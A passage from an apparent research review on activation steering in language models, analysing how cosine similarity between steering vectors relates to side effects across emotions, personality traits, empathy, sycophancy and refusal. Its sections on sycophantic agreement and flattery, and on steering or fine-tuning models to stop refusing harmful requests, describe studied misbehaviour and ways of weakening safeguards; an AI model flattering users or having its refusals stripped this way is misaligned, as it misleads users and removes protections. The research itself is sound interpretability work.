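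Steering grouped the emotions in the same way. Steering Moshi towards anger produced speech to which an emotion classifier gave an average probability of 0.33 for happiness and 0.18 for anger. When Moshi was steered towards surprise, the averages were 0.46 for happiness and 0.14 for surprise. Steering towards sadness gave an average of 0.65 for sadness. The study used no human listeners, so these results depend on a single classifier.

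Moshi's activations still distinguish these emotions clearly. A linear classifier trained on layer 8 separated anger from surprise with 91% accuracy for speakers absent from its training data. But subtracting neutral speech leaves a vector dominated by what anger, happiness and surprise have in common.

Using separate speakers can't remove the similarity created by the shared baseline, since both halves still use neutral speech. Split-half comparisons in general have this limitation. They show how well a direction reproduces on new examples, but an unintended difference can also reproduce perfectly. If every angry recording were louder than every neutral one, both halves would produce similar loudness directions.

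### Matching the prompts

Matching can remove recurring differences. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, studied three parts of a supportive reply: expressing concern, showing understanding of the person's situation, and asking about it. They computed a direction for each part by subtracting the average activation on 100 replies that lacked it from the average on 100 replies that had it. In three models, the direction for understanding had cosines of −0.25 to −0.32 with the direction for concern, and −0.45 to −0.53 with the direction for questions.

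These values could mean that the models treat understanding as the opposite of the other two parts, but they could also result from how often the parts occur together in the sampled replies. Suppose 30% of the replies with questions also show understanding, compared with 50% of the replies without questions. The direction for questions then contains −0.2 times the difference that understanding makes, which gives it a negative cosine with the direction for understanding.

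To test this, Ha and colleagues recomputed each direction in Llama-3.1-8B from new samples of the same collection of human-written support replies. In one version, the two sides of each direction had identical combinations of ratings on the other two parts of empathy. In the other, they left these ratings unmatched. Matching changed the cosine between understanding and concern from −0.40 to −0.12, and between understanding and questions from −0.41 to −0.14, so about two thirds of the apparent opposition came from the choice of replies.

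Matching also reduced a side effect. Steering towards questions lowered the score for concern by 0.05 with matched samples, compared with 0.12 without them, on a scale from 0 to 2. The intended effect on questions stayed about the same (0.61 with matching, 0.68 without). These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and one random seed, and the cosines have no error estimates. Matching covers only the properties that researchers have labelled, so replies with questions could still differ from the others in length or tone.

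Matching would help with a well-known kind of result in personality studies. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten personality traits and found a cosine of 0.75 between the vectors for calm and dependable. They interpret this as a cultural stereotype the model learned from its training text, that calm people tend to be reliable.

Their method rules out a shared neutral baseline. They used separate instructions and questions for each trait, and subtracted the average activation under instructions to suppress the trait from the average under instructions to express it.

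It doesn't rule out a common component, though. Without steering, the model's answers already scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable. A model told to be calm or dependable therefore has to change little from the usual assistant, whereas a model told to suppress these traits has to play a flawed character. Both vectors may consist largely of the difference between the assistant and a character unlike it. This would also explain why the vectors for careless and nervous, traits that both scored low without steering, had a cosine of 0.60. It is a weaker explanation for the cosine of 0.64 between outgoing and careless, because the unsteered model was moderately outgoing.

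Feng and colleagues compared their automated judges with human experts, which supports the trait scores but not the interpretation of the cosines. They also measured side effects for other pairs of traits. For example, steering towards nervousness raised the carelessness score from 3 to 18. The model's dependability score is already close to the maximum, so steering towards calm could hardly raise it, but steering away from calm could show whether dependability falls along with calm.

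That would test for a causal link but wouldn't explain where the similarity comes from. To separate the stereotype from the contrast with the assistant, one could make the same proportion of calm and nervous characters dependable. If the calm vector still resembled the dependable vector, the flawed characters could no longer explain the similarity.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) provide some outside support for the stereotype interpretation in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They built directions for 385 traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by having the model act out both ends of each scale, such as joyful and miserable. They then compared the similarities between these directions with trait similarities from 77 million human ratings of fictional characters, where two traits count as similar if the same characters score high on both. The two sets of similarities correlated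 at 0.77.

Shared prompts may also have contributed to this number. To get the model to act out a trait, Geng and colleagues named characters with extreme ratings on it. Traits that people rate similarly often have the same characters at the extremes, so their prompts share names, and the human ratings influence the model's directions through those names. On the same 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with character names and 0.64 without them. The lower number is the safer estimate, and it still shows that much of the similarity between trait directions follows human impressions.

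It doesn't settle the case of calm and dependable. The two main axes in the model's directions were warmth and competence, and each has a clearly more flattering end. A general contrast between admirable and flawed characters could therefore produce some of the agreement with human ratings too.

### What removing the common part does to cosines

Another remedy is to calculate the common component and subtract it from every direction. This changes the cosines in ways that are easy to misread. The simplest case has two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with cosine $c$. Removing from each the part that lies along the other gives

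$$u' = u - cv \qquad v' = v - cu \qquad \cos(u', v') = \frac{-c(1 - c^2)}{1 - c^2} = -c$$

If the original cosine is 0.6, the new one is −0.6, whatever the vectors represent. Ha and colleagues did this with three vectors, removing from each its overlap with the other two. In Llama, the cosine between understanding and concern went from −0.29 to +0.29, and the one between understanding and questions from −0.45 to +0.45. They attribute the reversal to the removal of different shared directions from each vector. But the three original cosines completely determine the new ones:

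$$\cos(a', b') = -\frac{\cos(a,b) - \cos(a,c)\cos(b,c)}{\sqrt{(1 - \cos^2(a,c))(1 - \cos^2(b,c))}}$$

The new cosines therefore contain no further information about the model.

Ha and colleagues restored the new vectors to their original lengths and compared their steering effects in Llama with those of the original vectors. The vector for questions kept 84% of its effect and the one for understanding kept 50%, while the small effect for concern rose slightly. This suggests that the removed parts had contributed to steering towards understanding. The 50% estimate is rough because the original effect of 0.32 varied by about 0.1 between random seeds.

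Subtracting an average from several directions has a similar effect on the cosines. After the subtraction, the $k$ remainders add up to zero. If they all have the same squared length $R$ and the same cosine $c$ with each other, the squared length of their sum is

$$kR + k(k-1)Rc = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

Kim and Choi subtracted the average over eight traits before comparing how each trait altered the model's output. This subtraction would give eight unrelated traits cosines of about −0.14. They report correlations between −0.24 and 0.00 for different traits, which is about what unrelated traits should give.

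When the study removed the main direction shared by the four emotion vectors in the speech model, Moshi, the cosine between anger and happiness fell from 0.69 to −0.56. Anger, happiness and surprise were all close to the removed direction, so the calculation for three vectors roughly applies and predicts −0.5. The new cosine therefore does not show that Moshi represents anger and happiness as opposites.

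### When the common part is a mechanism

The formula $G/(T+G)$ applies whether $g$ is an unwanted component or a shared mechanism. If refusals and warnings both depend on a model's estimate of danger, that estimate is part of $g$, and subtracting $g$ would make the two directions look unrelated. The side effects of many steered behaviours can also follow one common pattern, which could likewise come from an unwanted component or a shared mechanism.

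The results for Moshi's emotion vectors are hard to interpret. After the study removed the common direction completely, steering towards anger almost stopped working, with the average probability of anger falling from 0.18 to 0.02. The study concludes that the common direction carries what makes anger sound angry. However, what remained of the anger, happiness and surprise vectors made up only 12% to 21% of their squared length, and by the estimates above, noise makes up 21% to 25% of the anger and happiness vectors. The remainder, which the study scaled up to full strength, could therefore have been largely noise.

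Steering towards anger worked better when only half of the common component was removed than when all of it was left in. The probability of anger rose to 0.29 and the probability of happiness halved, so the remainder must contain some information specific to anger. The same change made steering towards surprise even less effective. A common component can help to produce an emotion while also making that emotion harder to separate from another.

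Intervening on the model's components can provide stronger evidence. Kim and Choi found 16 attention heads in Qwen3-4B, 1.4% of the total, that pass information about the trait from the prompt to the answer. They replaced the output of these heads with their output under the neutral prompt. They tested this with digits banned, because the model then tends to write the name of its favourite thing instead of a number. The replacement lowered the share of such names from 9.2% to 1.3% for ravens, from 21.4% to 1.4% for chub (a fish) and from 48% to 2.9% for the colour orange. For ice, the share fell only from 95% to 75%.

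The replacement left 95% to 96% of the internal difference between two traits of the same kind. Replacing eight other heads, which read the trait word directly from the prompt, reduced that difference to between 51% and 66% of its original size. The common part of the shift therefore seems to depend on largely different heads from the part that identifies the trait.

The separation isn't complete, because replacing the 16 heads also removed the tendency to write larger numbers for heavier animals. Still, several traits depend on these heads when the model follows an ordinary system prompt, so the heads are a good candidate for a shared mechanism. A researcher who treated the common component only as an artefact of the prompts would have missed them.

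## Side effects measured across 67 steered behaviours

The studies so far each compare too few behaviours to show how often similar directions go with side effects. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the other 66 in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, all open-weight models. Across the thousands of pairs this gives, the cosine between two directions mostly doesn't predict a side effect.

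### The cross-effect matrix

The behaviours include asking clarifying questions, writing unit tests, showing empathy and declining risky requests. For each, Ong and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They steered each model at one middle layer, on every token of the prompt and the answer.

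A side effect can appear only in contexts where the behaviour could occur. A model would not normally write unit tests when replying to an angry customer, for example. The researchers therefore used six contexts with 16 prompts each: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength, giving about 128,000 answers per model (67 × 96 × 5 × 4). A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

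For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores $s$ of target behaviour $j$ as the strength $\alpha$ of source behaviour $i$ increased. The average slope over all $P$ prompts is one entry of the cross-effect matrix:

$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 in steps of 0.01, and the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a shift of 0.4 points. The reported shifts cover this whole range, from steering against the source behaviour to steering towards it. Steering in one direction changes the score by about half as much, compared with the unsteered model.

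A straight line can miss an effect that rises and then falls. If the five scores were 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the slope would be zero. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the intended behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate strength, then declined as the answers became incoherent. Ong and colleagues reduced this problem by using only strengths at which the text stayed coherent. A straight line still fitted poorly for 12% to 23% of the prompts behind the significant effects, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but allowing for a curve improved the fit only a little.

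### Size of the side effects

Some directions didn't reliably change the behaviour they were meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable directions in the three models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median shift of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In one of the largest, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. In the same model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

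These medians describe only the significant effects. Two thirds of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B were not significant, so the typical pair has a smaller effect than 0.20. The smallest shift the study could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a pair that counts as uncoupled may still have a small effect.

Random directions shifted the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause the side effects. But the control covered only six entries of the matrix, with one random seed. As with Xu and Sun's ethics vectors, random directions can't reveal the effect of a component that all the steering vectors share. A difference-in-means direction for something irrelevant, such as the user's name, would be a stronger control.

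The scores are another source of uncertainty. A second judge from a different model family ranked answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, agreement with the judge reached the study's standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

### Elaboration as a mechanism or a style

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. This means that a product of two numbers gives a fair approximation of many entries:

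$$M_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

The number $a_i$ measures how strongly source $i$ pushes along the pattern, and $b_j$ measures how much target $j$ changes per unit of push. If $a_i = 2$, a target with $b_j = 0.3$ rises by 0.6 and one with $b_j = -0.2$ falls by 0.4. Sources with positive $a_i$ increase initiative, use of examples and teaching of prerequisites, and reduce punchiness and minimal answers. Ong and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between elaboration and terseness.

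Many steering directions may change a single internal signal for how much the model elaborates. That signal would be a shared mechanism if the model also relies on it for ordinary prompts. Alternatively, the directions may lengthen answers in different ways, and longer answers have more room for examples, suggestions and caveats. The behaviours would then share only a style of output.

To check the role of answer length, the researchers used unsteered answers to estimate how each score depends on length, subtracted this effect from all scores and recomputed the matrix. The pattern then explained 71% to 76% of the variance, up from 56% to 65%. A model in which steering affects scores only by changing answer length explained just 11% to 19%, so the judge giving longer answers higher scores does not fully explain the results.

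The pattern is still closely tied to length: how strongly a source produces it correlates at 0.93 or more with how much that source lengthens the answers. Subtracting the usual effect of length leaves in the effect of what the extra text contains, such as two more examples. The control makes a scoring artefact less likely, but it can't distinguish a single signal for elaboration from many separate mechanisms that produce fuller answers.

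The judge separates the behaviours well in ordinary text. By one measure, the scores of unsteered answers vary in about 30 independent ways, while the side effects vary in about five. This is some evidence against overlap between the scoring rules, but it is not decisive, because overlap shows up only when answers differ in the relevant property. If unsteered answers were all about equally elaborate, it would be hard to tell from their scores that several rules reward elaboration.

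Some of the rules overlap. For example, the rule for initiative rewards suggestions the user didn't ask for, and the rule for minimal answers penalises unrequested additions. But opposite definitions don't explain the matrix as a whole, because pairs of behaviours that almost never score high together in unsteered text were no more common among the significant side effects than among all pairs.

After the researchers subtracted the pattern, 43% to 50% of the significant side effects kept most of their size, and at least 80% kept their sign. These effects are better candidates for a specific link between two behaviours, but each one is hard to trust on its own because the median remainder was 0.08 to 0.14 points, close to the smallest shift the study could detect. The pattern accounts for 60% of the squared side effects on four core safety behaviours in Qwen, compared with 41% to 43% in the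 Gemma models.

To help settle whether elaboration is a mechanism, researchers could steer towards initiative while holding a candidate elaboration signal at its unsteered value, and check whether the use of examples still rises. They would also need to ablate the signal on ordinary prompts to test whether the model relies on it without steering.

### Opposite effects in the two directions

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. In a stricter test of both effects together, Ong and colleagues confirmed all 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

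Cosine similarity can't predict the signs of both effects, because $\cos(u, v) = \cos(v, u)$. Any symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both effects, so it gets one sign wrong.

A two-dimensional example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) be the directions for two behaviours, and suppose the model expresses A according to the first coordinate after the later layers and B according to the second. The later layers multiply the activation by a matrix $W$:

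$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W A = (1,\ 0.8), \qquad W B = (-0.5,\ 1)$$

Steering towards A raises B by 0.8, and steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine between A and B is zero, which would suggest no side effects. Comparing the directions after the later layers doesn't solve the problem, because the cosine between (1, 0.8) and (−0.5, 1) is 0.21, which is positive even though steering towards B lowers A.

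Two behaviours can share mechanisms even when their side effects on each other have opposite signs. In the example, the activation (1, 1) produces behaviour scores of (0.5, 1.8). Ablating A lowers both scores, to (−0.5, 1), while ablating B raises A's score and lowers B's, to (1, 0.8). If ordinary activations have components along both directions, each direction is a mechanism that both behaviours share.

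The steering vectors can also produce opposite signs without any interaction in later layers. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is thoroughness, and the score for disclosing uncertainty is half the first coordinate plus the second, since longer answers have more room for caveats. Steering towards thoroughness with (1, 0) raises the uncertainty score by 0.5. If the prompts used to build the uncertainty vector mostly led to short answers such as "I don't know", that vector might be (−0.4, 1). Steering with it raises the uncertainty score by 0.8 but lowers thoroughness by 0.4. Better-matched prompts would remove the opposite signs. With only one steering vector for each behaviour, the cross-effect matrix can't distinguish this case from a real interaction.

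A difference in size between two side effects is weaker evidence of asymmetry than a difference in sign. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering against sycophancy lowered a model's warmth from 61.5 to 26.5, while steering towards warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5 compared with 85.0. But the warmth vector raised warmth by only 4.5 points, whereas the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy by 39, and a vector that barely produces its intended effect is unlikely to have large side effects. The paper also notes that sycophancy was already close to its maximum.

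### How much cosine predicts

To test cosine as a predictor, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating cosine to side effects among the rest, and used it to predict every effect involving the omitted behaviour. Cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best variant reached 23% using whitening, which gives less weight to directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot. They chose the best variant for each model after seeing the results, so even 23% is somewhat optimistic.

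Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. If the two effects in 18% to 26% of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get 87% to 91% of the signs right. The symmetric part of the matrix, in which each pair has the same effect both ways, makes up 59% to 65% of the squared effects, including each direction's effect on its own behaviour. A good symmetric measure might therefore explain around half of the side effects, far more than any version of cosine did.

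Many steering directions share a common component. Removing the largest such component raised the share explained by cosine from 1% to 23% in Gemma-3-12B but lowered it from 19% to 3% in Qwen. The component apparently hid a relationship between cosine and side effects in Gemma and produced most of it in Qwen. Nobody could therefore know whether to remove it before computing cosine without first measuring the side effects.

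Cosines also depend on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same two attributes can have nearly orthogonal steering vectors at one layer and strongly opposed ones at another. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues steered each of 26 behaviours at its own layer and found that cosine did not predict side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, also did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

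The cosine between two vectors sometimes predicts the sign of a side effect but not its size. The vectors that Feng and colleagues built for nervous and careless have a cosine of 0.60. If each vector were also the direction along which the model expresses its trait, and the later layers changed nothing, steering towards nervousness would raise carelessness about 60% as much as it raises nervousness, but the measured figure was 18%.

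Cosine is more useful for comparing two sources than for comparing a source with a target. Ong and colleagues predicted the side effects of a new direction by copying those of the most similar direction they had already measured. This gave rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, the highest of any method they tried. The result makes sense because two nearly parallel vectors change the activation in nearly the same way, so later layers respond similarly. In the toy model, steering with (1, 0.1) gives (0.95, 0.9), much the same as steering with A. However, the method requires side effects to have been measured for other directions first.

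### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues also developed a forecast that needs no steered answers. It works as follows:

1. They collect 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, with the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five layers later.
2. For each target behaviour $j$, they train a linear probe at the later layer. This is a vector $r_j$ whose dot product with an activation predicts the judge's score.
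3. They fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. They pass the steering vector $v_i$ through $W$ and read the result with the probe:

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

In the two-dimensional example, the probes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the formula gives the correct effects of 0.8 and −0.5. The forecast effect of behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of B on A, because the formula uses the source behaviour's steering vector and the target behaviour's probe.

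The forecast predicted the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of side effects in the three models, counting only the tenth it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine did almost as well on its own largest predictions, at 66%, 75% and 67%. In a matched comparison, the forecast was 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance in each model. The forecast has the practical advantage of also covering target behaviours that lack a working steering vector.

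The forecast ranked all the side effects of a new source clearly better than plain cosine did. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe alone, without $W$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
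| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe on the real shift in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar source | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These correlations are modest and cover only the 37 to 46 target behaviours that the probes detected reliably. The forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30 when all 67 behaviours were included.

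The forecast was also poor at finding the largest side effects. Of the five side effects it ranked highest for each source, only 25% to 34% were among the largest tenth in the model. Ranking targets by their average change under other sources raised this to 42% to 54%. The target alone explains 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, so some behaviours are easy to change with almost any steering vector. A large side effect on such a behaviour is weak evidence of a specific link with the source.

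A successful forecast doesn't show that two behaviours share a mechanism either, because the probes and $W$ are fitted to correlations in ordinary text. If long answers usually contain examples, a probe for examples may respond to signs of a long answer. It could then be correct to forecast that a direction for thoroughness will raise the score for examples, even if separate components produce the two behaviours.

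$W$ also may not be a good description of what the layers do. In all three models, the setting that gave the best forecasts differed from the one that best predicted the later activations. $W$ also improved the forecasts most in Qwen, where it explained only 52% of the variance in those activations, and least in Gemma-3-12B, where it explained 92%. With only three models, this could be a coincidence. But $W$ may help partly because it gives more weight to directions along which ordinary activations vary, rather than because it follows the computation accurately.

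Replacing the prediction from $W$ with the real shift in activations clearly improved the rankings only in Gemma-3-12B, which suggests that the probes are the main weakness. Refitting the probes to steered activations raised the correlations for new sources to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later layer therefore contains much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can recover. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* trains its vectors on already steered activations because of the same mismatch between ordinary and steered activations. Some side effects may also depend on activations that ordinary prompts rarely produce.

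### Dependence on the method and the model

Ong and colleagues built all their directions in the same way. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects on all $n$ datasets outside the steered category as

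$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1. If two of four scores change by +0.1 and −0.1 and the others stay the same, entanglement is 0.07. Squaring removes the signs, so two interventions with opposite side effects can have the same entanglement.

In Llama-3.1-8B, two steering methods that both made the model invent fewer unsupported facts had opposite side effects. One method adds the main axis of variation among contrasting examples, and the other adds a difference-in-means vector from multiple-choice questions. The first made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while the second made it do so more often. The sign of a side effect can therefore depend on the steering vector as well as on the two behaviours. The methods also differ in which tokens they change, so the vectors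 may not be the only cause.

Side effects also depend on the model. Steering models away from contradicting a supplied text made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning political statements and Llama-3.1-8B agree more often with right-leaning ones. Any mechanism behind this effect must either differ between the two models or respond differently to their steering vectors.

Whatever the researchers steered, social behaviours such as sycophancy and trying to keep the user talking were among the most affected, along with moral and political judgements. Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. This fits the finding that the size of a side effect depends largely on the target. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may be one reason for the side effects, but they did not test this hypothesis.

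Side effects also depend on the strength of steering. The researchers normally rejected settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without this filter, steering refusal or hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. When two methods have different side effects, the difference may therefore be partly due to steering strength.

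### Cosine and joint steering

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, offer some evidence that cosine similarity predicts interference between steering vectors. They steered four models with two vectors at once, each at its own layer. One vector made the model answer in another language, and the other suppressed refusal or shortened the answer. Most of the vectors were nearly orthogonal, and changing the language while suppressing refusal usually worked well. Changing the language while shortening the answer was less reliable, and those vectors had a slight positive cosine at late layers.

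In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the vector against refusal lowered the steering score, compared with steering language alone, only for German and Russian. Those two languages' vectors also had the highest late-layer cosines with it. With nine languages, this match would happen by chance about one time in 36, but Kang and colleagues present it as one example from many combinations of models and languages. They also added the vectors at layers 12 and 28, not at the late layers where the cosine was highest. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the relationship as imperfect.

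For brevity, token counts may explain both the higher cosines and the worse joint steering. The cosine with the brevity vector was higher for languages that need more tokens to express the same text. Kang and colleagues also scored brevity by comparing the steered answer's token count with a baseline answer's. If the baseline answers are in English, a language that needs more tokens will score worse even when its answer contains no more information. Translating the answers into English before comparing their lengths would show whether a higher cosine still goes with worse joint steering.

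## Selective steering as evidence that behaviours are separate

Ong and colleagues found no significant side effect for at least half of the pairs they tested in each of their three models. Some researchers treat the absence of a side effect as evidence that two behaviours have separate mechanisms. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* about a model's tendencies to repeat users' mistakes, agree with their correct claims and flatter them.

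### Three behaviours in one set of prompts

The prompts cover arithmetic problems and eight collections of simple statements. In each prompt, the user proposes an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks what the model thinks. It counts as sycophantic agreement if the model repeats a false claim, and as genuine agreement if it repeats a true one. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's claim is true.

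Vennemeyer and colleagues independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. Their users introduced themselves as professors, so that praise for a subtraction would clearly be excessive. Some replies contained lukewarm remarks instead, such as "That's a passable question", so that the praise direction wouldn't respond to every comment about the user. The researchers also kept only problems that the model reliably solved when the user proposed no answer, since a model may repeat a false claim just because it doesn't know the answer.

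They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from the activation at the end of the reply. To compare behaviours, they took the main axis of each behaviour's directions across the nine datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the axes for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but only 0.07 by layer 25. These two axes became moderately similar again from layer 30. The cosine between the praise axis and each agreement axis stayed below 0.2. Four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

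### Target effects and side effects

The researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement and praise, but against genuine agreement, because the models already agreed with every true claim. The table gives the average change across layers in percentage points, with the largest cross-effect in brackets.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
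| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These averages include layers where steering hardly worked. The target effect was at least 3 points and at least three times the largest cross-effect in 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the model and behaviour.

The measure of praise is narrow. The model had to complete "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the result was flattering. This test would miss a change in how often the model gives praise unprompted.

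Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 prompts about common misconceptions, without first checking what the model knew. The effects were much smaller.

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Against sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Against genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
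| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |

In a third test, users pressed a false belief over several turns. Steering with the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic-agreement vector and 0.10 with the genuine-agreement vector. The paper describes the genuine-agreement vector's effects as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.10 increase.

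### Harm judgements and refusals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its decision to refuse. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and built a direction for each of the two, using different tokens. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. The refusal direction contrasts refused and accepted requests a few tokens later, at the end of the markers between the request and the reply.

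They chose these tokens after looking at the models' mistakes. When a model refused a harmless request, its activation at the end of the request was on average closer to those of harmless requests, but its activation at the later token was closer to those of refused requests. Harmful requests that the model accepted showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the pattern at the later token appeared only in the later layers. Because the models were unsteered, this is direct evidence about how they process ordinary inputs.

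The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet steering with either could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so judging a request to be more harmful would move the model away from "No", the word typical of a refusal. On harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, steering against harmfulness changed the answer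 to "No", but steering against refusal didn't.

This result shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm unchanged. The refusal direction may directly favour the word "No". Subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", the answer that means a request is harmful, although removing a refusal signal should not make a harmless request seem dangerous. Suppose steering towards refusal raises the score for "Certainly" by 1, through the judgement of harm, and directly raises the score for "No" by 3. The model would still answer "No", which would hide the change in judgement. Using neutral answers such as "red" and "blue", and swapping their meanings on half of the prompts, would avoid this problem.

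The researchers also fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful requests and found that the internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. But they report similar results for the refusal representation, so fine-tuning didn't separate the two.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used a similar argument to infer separate systems from brain injuries. In a double dissociation, one patient does well on one task but badly on another, and a second patient does the reverse. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates the argument with two patients, HM and KF. After brain surgery, HM could repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally.

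HM's case, taken alone, fits a model in which information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, because his damage could have affected only the second stage. KF's case doesn't fit this model, because damage to short-term memory should have impaired long-term memory too. Together, the two cases support a model with a separate route into long-term memory.

A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be more demanding than the other. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give the example of a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, although both depend on the knee.

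Even two opposite impairments can result from damage to a single system. Suppose performance on task I stays high until damage is severe, while performance on task II declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95% on task I and 60% on task II, and a severely injured one 5% and 10%. Each patient's better task is different, but the second patient is worse than the first at both. To rule out this explanation, Davies requires a cross-over, in which each patient outperforms the other on one task.

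A cross-over doesn't prove that the systems are completely separate. Davies describes two components that both tasks use, with task I relying more on the first and task II on the second. Partial damage to either component then mainly impairs the task that relies on it more. He therefore treats a double dissociation as evidence that can favour one theory over another, rather than as proof.

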